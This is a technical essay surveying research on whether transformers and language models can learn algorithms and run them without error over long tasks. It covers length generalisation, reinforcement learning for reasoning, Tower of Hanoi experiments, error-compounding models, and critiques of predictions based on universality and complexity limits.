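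Joshi and colleagues would ideally like to learn short programs. There are only about 2^S programs of S bits, so a number of examples proportional to S is enough to single out a good one, however long it runs. But trying every program to find it would take far too long. The researchers construct a class of predictors for Turing machines with S states that avoids this search when the training data includes the steps of the computation. The number of examples needed then depends mainly on the size of the machine, and the computing time is polynomial in the machine's running time.

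*CoT Information* (2025) points out that each record of a Turing machine's steps reveals part of its rule table, and that which part depends on the input. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number has three rules, one each for reading a 1, a 0 and a blank square. Its steps for 1011 reveal the first two, but it uses the blank-square rule only if every digit is a 1. That happens for one in 256 random eight-digit strings and about one in a million 20-digit strings. A learner could therefore train on many random 20-digit strings and score almost perfectly without ever seeing the blank-square rule.

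### Proofs that include learning

*Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, by Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma, extends proofs of expressivity to cover learning. It requires a way to score networks on n training examples so that, with 99 percent probability over the choice of examples, the network with the best score is also accurate on new inputs. A limited number of examples is unlikely to identify a construction that works only when its weights have exactly the right values.

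Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that multiplies its input by a long series of weights, all equal to 1, and outputs "yes" if the result is above one half. If there are 100 weights and each is 3 percent too small, an input of 1 becomes about 0.05 and the output is wrong. They therefore insert extra layers that round each intermediate result to 0 or 1. Every weight can then be off by as much as a third without changing the output.

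Wei and colleagues used the same idea to build transformers that simulate Turing machines. Pérez and colleagues had marked positions with numbers as small as 1/n², which a slight disturbance would obscure. Wei and colleagues instead write each position in binary and use a binary search through the machine's earlier steps to find when it last wrote to a square. For a machine that runs for T steps, the number of training examples needed is polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and log T. Under existing methods of analysis, earlier constructions would have needed at least T examples.

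Surprisingly, these examples consist only of inputs and final answers. That doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the definition assumes that someone can find the network with the best score. Wei and colleagues say that optimisation problems can remain and are unresolved even for two-layer networks. The number of layers in their construction also grows with log T, so a network learned for short runs doesn't automatically handle much longer ones. Their standard is clearly better than asking only whether suitable weights exist, but a network can meet it and still be impossible to train.

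### Inputs longer than any in training

Whether a network has learned an algorithm or something that merely resembles one is often invisible until it gets a longer input. Researchers call success on such inputs length generalisation. In 2022, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind published a large test of it, based on the Chomsky hierarchy. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this ranking of languages in the 1950s, and each level corresponds to a more powerful kind of machine:

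| Level | Machine | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | Parity |
| Context-free | Finite automaton with a stack | Reversing a string |
| Context-sensitive | Turing machine with a tape proportional to the input | Writing a string twice |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine with unlimited tape | Simulating any program |

Delétang and colleagues trained several network architectures on 15 tasks from the first three levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, generalised on the regular tasks but mostly not on tasks at higher levels. A recurrent network with a stack could also reverse strings, and one with a tape could copy them. Transformers did not fit this ranking, because they were close to chance on long parity problems even though parity is at the lowest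 level.

The hierarchy therefore predicted quite well what recurrent networks would learn. The transformers in this experiment had to answer without writing intermediate steps. A lack of expressive power doesn't explain their failure on parity, since a shallow transformer can compute parity at all the lengths tested.

Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can reproduce any finite automaton with far fewer layers than there are symbols in the input. They called such solutions shortcuts. In their experiments, trained transformers found shallow solutions that were accurate on inputs like the training data, but accuracy fell when the inputs were longer or had a different mix of symbols.

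Parity shows how this can happen. A transformer can estimate the number of ones and learn which totals are odd. If it trains on random 40-bit strings, the total is between 10 and 30 more than 99.9 percent of the time, so it gets almost no practice with other totals, such as the 250 or so ones in a typical 500-bit test string. A network that updates a single parity bit at each symbol doesn't have this problem. Liu and colleagues found that training on step-by-step solutions, together with a preference for recent positions, made transformers much more robust.

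In 2024, Kaiying Hou, Malach and colleagues extended the step-by-step approach with Turing Programs, in which the model writes out the whole tape after each step, copying the previous version with a small change. The model needs to learn only how to copy text and make a local edit, and the same format works for any algorithm. With this format, transformers trained to add numbers of up to 50 digits could add 100-digit numbers. They also generalised to longer inputs when imitating randomly generated Turing machines.

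The method is wasteful, since 1,000 steps on a tape of 100 squares take about 100,000 tokens. Doubling the length is also a modest test for an algorithm that should work at every length. But these results are evidence against the view that transformers can learn only shortcuts, because the same general design fails or succeeds on longer inputs depending on whether its training data contains the algorithm's steps and how the data presents them.

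### Reinforcement learning without supplied steps

People have written down the steps for addition, but not for most of the problems they want a model to solve. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore use reinforcement learning. The model generates complete responses, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. If this works, the model can find steps that nobody supplied.

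Checking only the final answer lets through a lot of bad reasoning. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) notes that if a model picks a wrong bit somewhere in a parity calculation, its final answer is still right half the time. In those cases, the reward reinforces the mistake.

Reinforcement learning may work anyway because the model has already seen some worked solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers on parity problems, some with worked steps and the rest with only the answer. After ordinary next-token training, the models wrote out the steps about as often as steps appeared in the training data. Their answers were correct when they wrote out the steps but no better than chance when they answered immediately.

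When a quarter of the training examples include steps, a model that samples its responses is therefore right 62.5 percent of the time. But if it always picks the most probable token, it never writes out the steps. If p is the share of examples with steps, the model continues after the first token with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so stopping is more likely whenever p is below one third. In experiments with 50 bits, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent after millions of examples.

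Reinforcement learning then fixed this almost at once. Responses with steps are always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only the correct responses doubles the odds of writing out the steps. If 25 percent of responses include the steps, one round raises that share to 40 percent, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1 percent, passing it takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model with a reward that checks the whole chain. They also found that rewarding only the final answer usually worked for transformers.

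The same pattern appeared when small transformers multiplied five-digit numbers. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and steps in a tenth of the data, the model never learned the steps from next-token training, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. On this account, reinforcement learning strengthens algorithms that the model can already carry out occasionally, but doesn't discover new ones. That could still be very useful, because text from the internet contains worked solutions to a huge range of problems.

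*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to discovery, because the training data contains no worked solutions and the reward depends only on the final answer. The input lists the links of two separate chains of points in any order, then names a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no fixed-depth transformer can always do this in a single pass, but a one-layer transformer can do it by writing down one point after another.

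A simplified one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the chain if enough of the training problems start near its end. It can then do this from any starting point. If every problem starts far from the end, even exponentially long training leaves the model almost unchanged.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the untrained model has a 20 percent chance of jumping to the other chain at every step. After two steps, it is on the right chain 68 percent of the time, so better steps noticeably increase the reward. After 30 steps, it is on the right chain only 50.00001 percent of the time, and improving a single step makes almost no difference. As with parity, the learner gets no partial credit on these long problems, although it does on easy ones.

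The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward along the chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They measured accuracy on problems at difficulty level 15:

| Levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
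| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

In the last row, the model did much better on the hardest problems when trained only on easier ones than when trained on the hardest ones. It also solved problems harder than those it was trained on without anyone supplying the steps. Training only on very easy problems did not work, so someone has to choose a suitable range of difficulty.

When easy versions of a problem aren't available, a trainer with worked solutions can create easier versions by giving the model part of each solution as a hint. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) tried this on a chain of parity problems in which each answer depends on the one before. The hint covered nearly the whole solution at first and became shorter as the model improved. With some amounts of training data, this method succeeded where supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement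 learning failed.

### Whether random weights favour short programs

Some researchers are more optimistic about what training finds, because they think neural networks have a built-in bias toward simple algorithms. In their argument, part of a looped transformer acts as a universal machine, and other weights store a program for it. If all the weights are chosen at random and each has f bits, a program that occupies m weights appears in a fraction 2^(−fm) of the possible settings for the storage area. A shorter program fixes fewer weights, so it comes up exponentially more often, which creates a bias toward simplicity without anyone having to add one.

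This limits the error of an idealised learner that considers every setting of the weights and relies more on those that have predicted the data better so far. If some setting predicts the data perfectly, the learner's total error in bits is at most the number of bits needed to specify that behaviour in the weights. Here, that is f times the number of weights in the universal machine and the stored program together. The limit doesn't increase with the amount of data, so the learner must eventually predict well if a short program generates the data.

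The published outline of the proof gives a rather loose limit. For each bit of program, its construction uses about 2.5 weights for every number in the list that the transformer keeps at each position. If that list has 1,000 numbers and the weights have 16 bits, each bit of program adds about 40,000 bits to the limit. A language model's training data is large enough to make such a guarantee meaningful for fairly short programs, and a better construction could tighten the limit.

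The bigger gap is between the idealised learner and gradient descent. Nobody can try every setting of the weights, so gradient descent starts from one setting and makes small changes. The two get different results on parity. A program for the parity of 32 secret positions needs only a short loop and a list of 64 bits marking the positions. A learner that favoured short programs and could search all of them would find it from a modest number of examples, but gradient descent on answers alone does not find it in any reasonable time. The random networks of Lewandowski and colleagues don't support the argument either, because a network can be universal without favouring short programs.

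Defenders can reply that parity is unusually hard to learn. In most practical tasks, a partly correct method does better than guessing, so gradient descent has a signal to follow. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their chains. With some parameter settings, their transformer gets almost every answer right by wandering back and forth along the correct chain until it reaches the end. The reward ignores the length of the response, so training could settle on one of these settings, but under their assumptions the transformer learns to go straight to the end. Training therefore favors the faster algorithm in this case, but only when the training problems include easy ones. Nobody has proved that gradient descent generally favors short programs when it trains neural networks.

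## Whether trained models can carry out long algorithms without error

A model that has learned the right algorithm can still make mistakes when executing it, and these mistakes often determine whether it completes a long computation.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99.99 percent accuracy per step, it would complete 10,000 steps without error about 37 percent of the time.

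Researchers often use the Tower of Hanoi to test whether trained models can carry out long algorithms without error. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on one of them. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. To have an even chance of making that many moves without a mistake, a model would need an error rate of about 7 in 10 million moves.

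We can also fix the chance of success and ask how far a model will get. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this distance the horizon length. For a chance of success s, it is ln(s)/ln(p). With s at one half, that gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |
| 99.9999% | 693,147 |

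A short test would hardly distinguish the second model from the third, yet the third can carry out ten times as many steps. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, relied on similar assumptions in 2023 when he argued that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. Sinha and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula, because a tiny improvement per step can make an enormous difference over a long task.

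Real errors are often not independent. Some steps may be much harder than others, one mistake may make the next more likely, and accuracy may fall as the text gets longer. The formula also leaves out error correction. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of steps right, and a checker catches 99.9 percent of its wrong steps and makes it try again. About one step in 100,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, a thousandfold improvement for about one percent more attempts. That would still leave about ten mistakes in the 20-disk puzzle.

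### Early tests

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested the language models of early 2023 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time. With four-digit numbers, it was right only 4 percent of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. The logic puzzles gave clues about the residents of a row of houses, such as who lives in the red one. GPT-4 solved all the puzzles with two houses and two attributes per house, 10 percent of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

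Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but was right only 2 percent of the time when it multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit one, just outside that range. Training on worked solutions didn't carry over to larger problems either, and neither did training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without worked solutions.

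Some wrong products still had the right first or last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digits are fairly easy to guess, so a model can learn both patterns without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that these models were matching patterns from their training data, and that compounding errors might be an inherent limit of transformers.

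The first conclusion fits the evidence well, but the second goes beyond it, because the experiments covered only a few models and a few ways of writing out the problems. The way a problem is written out strongly affects how well a model does. In an experiment described in Quanta Magazine, Tom Goldstein and colleagues marked each digit with its position in the number. Their transformer, trained on 20-digit additions, got 98 percent of 100-digit additions right, compared with about 3 percent without the marks.

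In 2024, a developer reported on Twitter that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, could act as a Turing machine. The prompt contained tapes from existing runs but not the machine's rules. The model reportedly worked out the rules and computed new sequences correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues gave Llama 4 an easier task, looking up rules in a table.

An informal demonstration like this can show that a model can do something, but is poor evidence about rare errors. Even 10,000 correct steps in a row would show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound is more than 400 times the rate that the 20-disk puzzle allows.

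### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most debated test came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, getting pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and a program checked every move.

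In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning tasks.

The collapse looks sudden partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model with a constant error rate of one percent per move would solve the puzzle 73 percent of the time with five disks, 28 percent with seven and 0.6 percent with nine. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse. If Claude's nearly perfect score with five disks is taken to mean 90 percent, a constant error rate would give 42 percent with eight disks, but its actual score was close to zero. Claude also sometimes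 went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with ten. Its error rate per move must have depended on the size of the puzzle.

Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply argues that the models had some awareness of how much text they could produce, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, takes many moves, but each one is easy to work out. The reply also recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves, to separate "reasoning from typing".

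The complaint about impossible puzzles was justified, because the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The models' failures at those sizes were therefore not evidence about their abilities. Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to use only smaller versions of the river puzzle, and also dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles.

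A wrong or missing answer in such a test can have at least four explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What Apple found |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Correct moves until the text runs out | With eight disks, a first wrong move around move 40 of 255 |
| Refusal to write a long answer | No list of moves, or an incomplete one | Shorter chains of thought on the hardest puzzles, but wrong moves in the lists they did write |
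| Unreliability | Occasional success, less often on longer puzzles | DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18.2 percent of the time |
| Inability | No success, however many attempts | Almost no success on larger puzzles in 25 attempts |

The 64,000-token limit may have mattered at the largest sizes. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000. The prompt called for complete lists of moves in both the chain of thought and the answer, and two such lists would exceed the limit. With eight disks, though, a list takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size.

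The evidence that models can't carry out long algorithms is weaker than the word "collapse" suggests. A model that fails 25 times out of 25 could still have a success rate of up to about 11 percent. With eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly unreliable rather than incapable. In the river puzzle, however, the models mostly failed with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 crossings, too few for errors to compound much. The difficulty there was finding a valid plan, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

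The most striking result was that giving the model the algorithm didn't help in the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. But the checkers algorithm was to try moves and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but it is recursive, so the model has to keep track of several unfinished subproblems at once. The result is therefore better evidence of poor execution in the Tower of Hanoi than in the checkers puzzle.

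Shojaee and colleagues didn't let the models run code, because programs for these puzzles are well known and would reveal little about the models' own reasoning. They compare this to a maths exam that forbids software. That is reasonable for a test of unaided execution, but the scores don't measure what a model with an interpreter can do.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the test. They gave each model a table of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Models with as few as four billion weights could do a single step with high accuracy.

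Without a chain of thought, models soon made errors. Within 15 turns, the chance that Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in this test, had made no errors fell below 50%. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the formula pⁿ doesn't account for because it uses the same p for every turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected all the earlier totals, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong totals, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more errors they inserted. This happened in larger models too. A likely reason is that next-token prediction trains a model to continue a text with more of the same, and a text full of mistakes is more likely to continue with another mistake.

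Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this problem, even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. They worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models without a chain of thought.

The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in one response while still getting the total right at least 80 percent of the time. The last column converts this into a constant error rate:

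| Model | Steps in one response | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Frontier models that had to answer without a chain of thought couldn't complete more than six steps. The reasoning models also differ widely, so one model's failure is weak evidence about the others and even weaker evidence about transformers in general. Even so, at GPT-5's error rate, the chance of completing a million steps without a mistake would be practically zero.

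The test is limited because it uses addition, which a model can do in any order or in groups, rather than an inherently sequential task like tracking five books through a list of rearrangements. Sinha and colleagues also describe their results as observations about current models rather than properties of transformers, and note that fine-tuning on the task might change those results.

### A million steps without a mistake

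Two months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). For every move, they made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought.

Each call contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, which is enough to determine the next move. For an even number of disks, one well-known method is to move the smallest disk to the next peg on odd-numbered turns and make the only legal move that doesn't involve it on even-numbered turns. The model returned its move and the resulting position, and a program copied both into the next call. The calls left out the rest of the history, so a long record of moves couldn't interfere with the model's choice.

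The program asked for the same step repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the right answer wins with probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Over all 1,048,575 moves, this gives the following chances of a perfect run:

| Lead required | 99% accuracy per vote | 99.9% accuracy per vote |
|---|---|---|
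| 1 (no real vote) | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 | Practically zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

Each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 100 in the first column and 1,000 in the second. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

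Voting works this well only if each vote covers a small step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99 percent accuracy per move, fewer than one response in 20,000 would be entirely correct, so a vote would rarely include two correct responses. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole run would cost more than 10,000 times as much. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting hardly increased the number of additions a model could do in one response.

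For voting to work, errors also have to differ between attempts. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or had the wrong format and asked the model again, which reduced the number of repeated errors.

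The run shows that a system built on a language model need not eventually go wrong in a long computation. Engineers have long built reliable computers and communication links from parts that sometimes fail, and the same methods work here. But the model received both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment tested only whether the system could carry out a procedure, not whether the model could find one. The program kept the state and counted the votes, and a few lines of ordinary code could replace the model, as a small table could in Schuurmans's universal machine.

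Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether some important problems can't be divided into small steps, or can be divided only in ways that nobody can find. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version of their method in which the model also proposes how to divide the problem.

### What kind of errors models make

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran a better test of Apple's claim that supplying an algorithm doesn't help. They asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and gave them a rule for choosing each disk directly. The position of the last 1 in the binary form of n, counted from the right, gives the disk for move n. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary and its last 1 is third from the right, so move 12 uses the third-smallest disk. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not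 work. Accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves.

Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to noise in attention. At each step the model should attend to a few relevant tokens, but it also gives slight weight to many similar ones. These small errors build up with the length of the text, and a wrong token comes out once their total crosses a threshold. In their formula, one parameter r measures the noise, and another, q, counts the directions in which the model might plausibly go wrong. With q equal to 2, the formula for accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

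1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The shape of this curve differs from that of independent errors. If we set both to 50 percent at length 100, they predict:

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

When noise accumulates, a model's results are nearly perfect on short tasks but drop steeply as tasks get longer. Shojaee and colleagues described this pattern as a collapse. It can happen even if the model uses the same method at every length.

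Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including multiplication and list reversal, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted well in nearly every case, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt prescribed a particular method, so the model may have used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

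A formula with two adjustable parameters can match many falling curves, so a good fit doesn't prove the explanation. Another of their experiments tests it more directly. If irrelevant digits distract the model, labelling each digit should help, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials (407 becomes 4x² + 7) and multiply those. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Like Goldstein's position marks, this suggests that the models had more trouble finding the right digits than understanding multiplication.

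The theorem by Qiao and colleagues about the shrinking influence of a single token suggests that the right token and a wrong one may have similar scores in a very long text. Programs usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so they will sometimes pick the wrong one even if the right one scores higher.

Errors can also cluster. In tests without tools on the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, *LEAD* (2026) found that most errors came from a few hard steps. Breaking the task into pieces was necessary for stable results, but clustering limits how much voting can help. If a model gets a certain step right only 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of getting that step right to 23 percent, and a larger required lead reduces it further. The system then needs an independent check or a different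 way of posing the step.

### Newer models, with and without tools

The problem persists in more recent models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle with exact rules, and again reports a sharp collapse on longer puzzles. GPT-5 Pro can take in 400,000 tokens and Gemini 3 Pro Preview about a million, so a solution of a few hundred moves fits easily. Several stronger models have come out since.

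Tools largely remove the difficulty when the algorithm is known. Raju and Netrapalli point out that language models can easily write code for all the tasks in their study. Long tasks for which the model has no ready-made algorithm remain difficult.

*ExeWorldBench* (October 2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to cause the next. In one task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on scenes with 13 stages as on short ones. The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five stages when the model worked on its own, but declined more gradually when it worked through Claude Code, a coding tool. GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, declined least. The benchmark measures whether a model can design a working chain of events, so a low score may reflect a bad design rather than an error in execution.

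*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) gave 15 frontier models 77 long tasks in a computer terminal, where they could run programs. Many runs kept making progress for hours without passing the final test, and much of the total cost went on the last hour of failed runs. The paper describes the main challenge as keeping partial progress and turning it into a finished result, as well as reasoning about each step.

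Neither benchmark separately measures the error rate per step on a known algorithm. The clearest figures for that come from 2025 models such as GPT-5, and today's models probably do better. The size of the improvement matters little for tasks that a program can do or check, because the system can hand the steps to the program or retry the wrong ones. It matters much more for judgements that no program can check, such as deciding which of 10,000 complaint letters are justified.

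## Forecasts drawn from universality and from complexity limits, and how they fared

People have used theorems about neural networks to predict that language models will do anything a computer can, and also that they will never do certain things, however large they get. By the end of 2026, some of these predictions were old enough to check.

### From "universal" to "will do the task"

Lewandowski and colleagues give the most explicit version of the optimistic argument. They argue that if a computer can reason, however we define reasoning, then any universal machine can too, and they have proved that Llama 4 is universal when it extends its own output. They infer that a prompt exists for every computable behaviour, so a failure to get any such behaviour "can, in principle, be attributed to a failure of prompt engineering".

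This is a conclusion about what some prompt would do, given unlimited time and memory. A forecast that a system will actually do a task needs several premises, and each of them has known exceptions:

| Premise | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| An algorithm for the task exists | Deciding whether any given program will halt |
| The algorithm fits the available time and memory | Perfect chess by working through every position |
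| Training or prompting finds it | Learning the parity of 32 secret positions from answers alone |
| The system runs it reliably | A million moves in a row at 99.9 percent accuracy per move |

Chess is a finite game, so an algorithm for perfect play exists. But there are more than 10^40 possible positions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10^23 years.

The theorem about Llama 4 shows only that if an algorithm exists, some input would make the system run it. Suppose someone is sure that an algorithm exists and gives each of the other premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. They should then give the task about a one in three chance.

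Lewandowski and colleagues found that untrained networks pass the same universality test as Llama 4, so universality can't explain the difference between a good model and a useless one. They attribute the difference to programmability, and argue that reasoning models become more programmable by learning to search for better prompts. If so, we need to forecast how programmable models will become, which the universality theorem doesn't help us do.

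The argument is also hard to test. If every failure counts as a bad prompt, no failure can count against it.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accuse AI developers in general of moving too easily from theoretical possibility to practical feasibility. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line that "possible in principle bakes no bread". That criticism is fair, but their claim to have proved that human-like AI is infeasible is much harder to defend.

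### A budget of N²d operations

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make a simpler pessimistic argument in *Hallucination Stations*, starting from the amount of computation attention requires. If a prompt has N tokens and the model represents each with d numbers, comparing every token with every other takes about N²d operations. That number depends on the length of the prompt, not the difficulty of the question. On their computer, Llama 3.2 3B always used 109,243,372,873 operations for a 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

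That measurement is far larger than N²d, which is less than 900,000 for this model (d = 3,072). Nearly all the computation came from multiplying by the model's 3.2 billion weights, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. Attention accounts for most of the computation only when prompts are very long. The difference doesn't affect the argument, which only requires the amount of computation to be the same for easy and hard questions.

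Sikka and Sikka then cite the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It shows that a computer with sufficiently more time can solve some yes-or-no problems that it can't solve with less. From this they derive their own theorem that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

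The 1965 theorem is sound, and so is the principle that nobody can finish a task in fewer steps than it requires. But one of the examples is to list every string of k tokens that can be made from a set of n. There are n^k of these, so with ten tokens and strings of length 20 the list has 10^20 entries. No language model can write that list, but neither can any other computer. Sikka and Sikka add that a model can't work out how many strings there are either. This is wrong, because the answer is n^k, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

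Their next example is multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and n columns, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. For n = 100, that is a million. However, the prompt has to contain both tables, so it has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² alone is 400 million. In general N is at least 2n², which makes N²d at least 4n⁴d. This is more than n³ for every n, so the task never exceeds the budget that is supposed to rule it out. (Whether a single pass can arrange its operations suitably is a separate question, which the TC0 bound addresses.)

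The usual method isn't the fastest either, so n³ is not a minimum. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems take more than a given amount of time, but it doesn't show that any particular everyday task is one of them. Each task needs its own proof, and such proofs are rare.

The biggest mistake is to treat the limit on computation in one pass as the limit for a whole response. In one version of the paper, Sikka and Sikka give N²d as the computation needed to generate a single token. In another, it is the computation needed to produce "the resulting sequence", meaning the list of vectors that attention outputs, not a finished answer. Either way, a model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes. In a forum thread about the paper, the commenter hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.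 Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that with polynomially many intermediate steps, transformers can solve every problem in P, which includes yes-or-no problems that take n³ steps and many that take far more.

Sikka and Sikka said that intuitively they didn't think reasoning models escape the limit, but they left a more rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each token still comes from the same bounded operation, and a single reasoning step may be too hard for it. But a model can often split a hard step into easier ones, which is the purpose of writing steps down.

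The paper's other reason is that the number of tokens available for reasoning is far too small for many tasks. This is correct for some tasks, and it is the most useful point in the paper. If a task needs a billion steps and the model may write only 64,000 tokens, the model can't carry them all out in its text. But this limit depends on how many tokens someone will pay for, and the argument doesn't need the time hierarchy theorem. The paper cites Apple's Tower of Hanoi results from "The Illusion of Thinking" as support. Later that year, a system built on GPT-4.1 mini made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle.

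Agents get around the limit even more easily because they can write and run code, and an ordinary interpreter multiplies two 100-by-100 matrices in a fraction of a second. One version of the paper accepts that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that is supposed to cover agents, since an agent can call a model repeatedly.

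### Checking another agent's work

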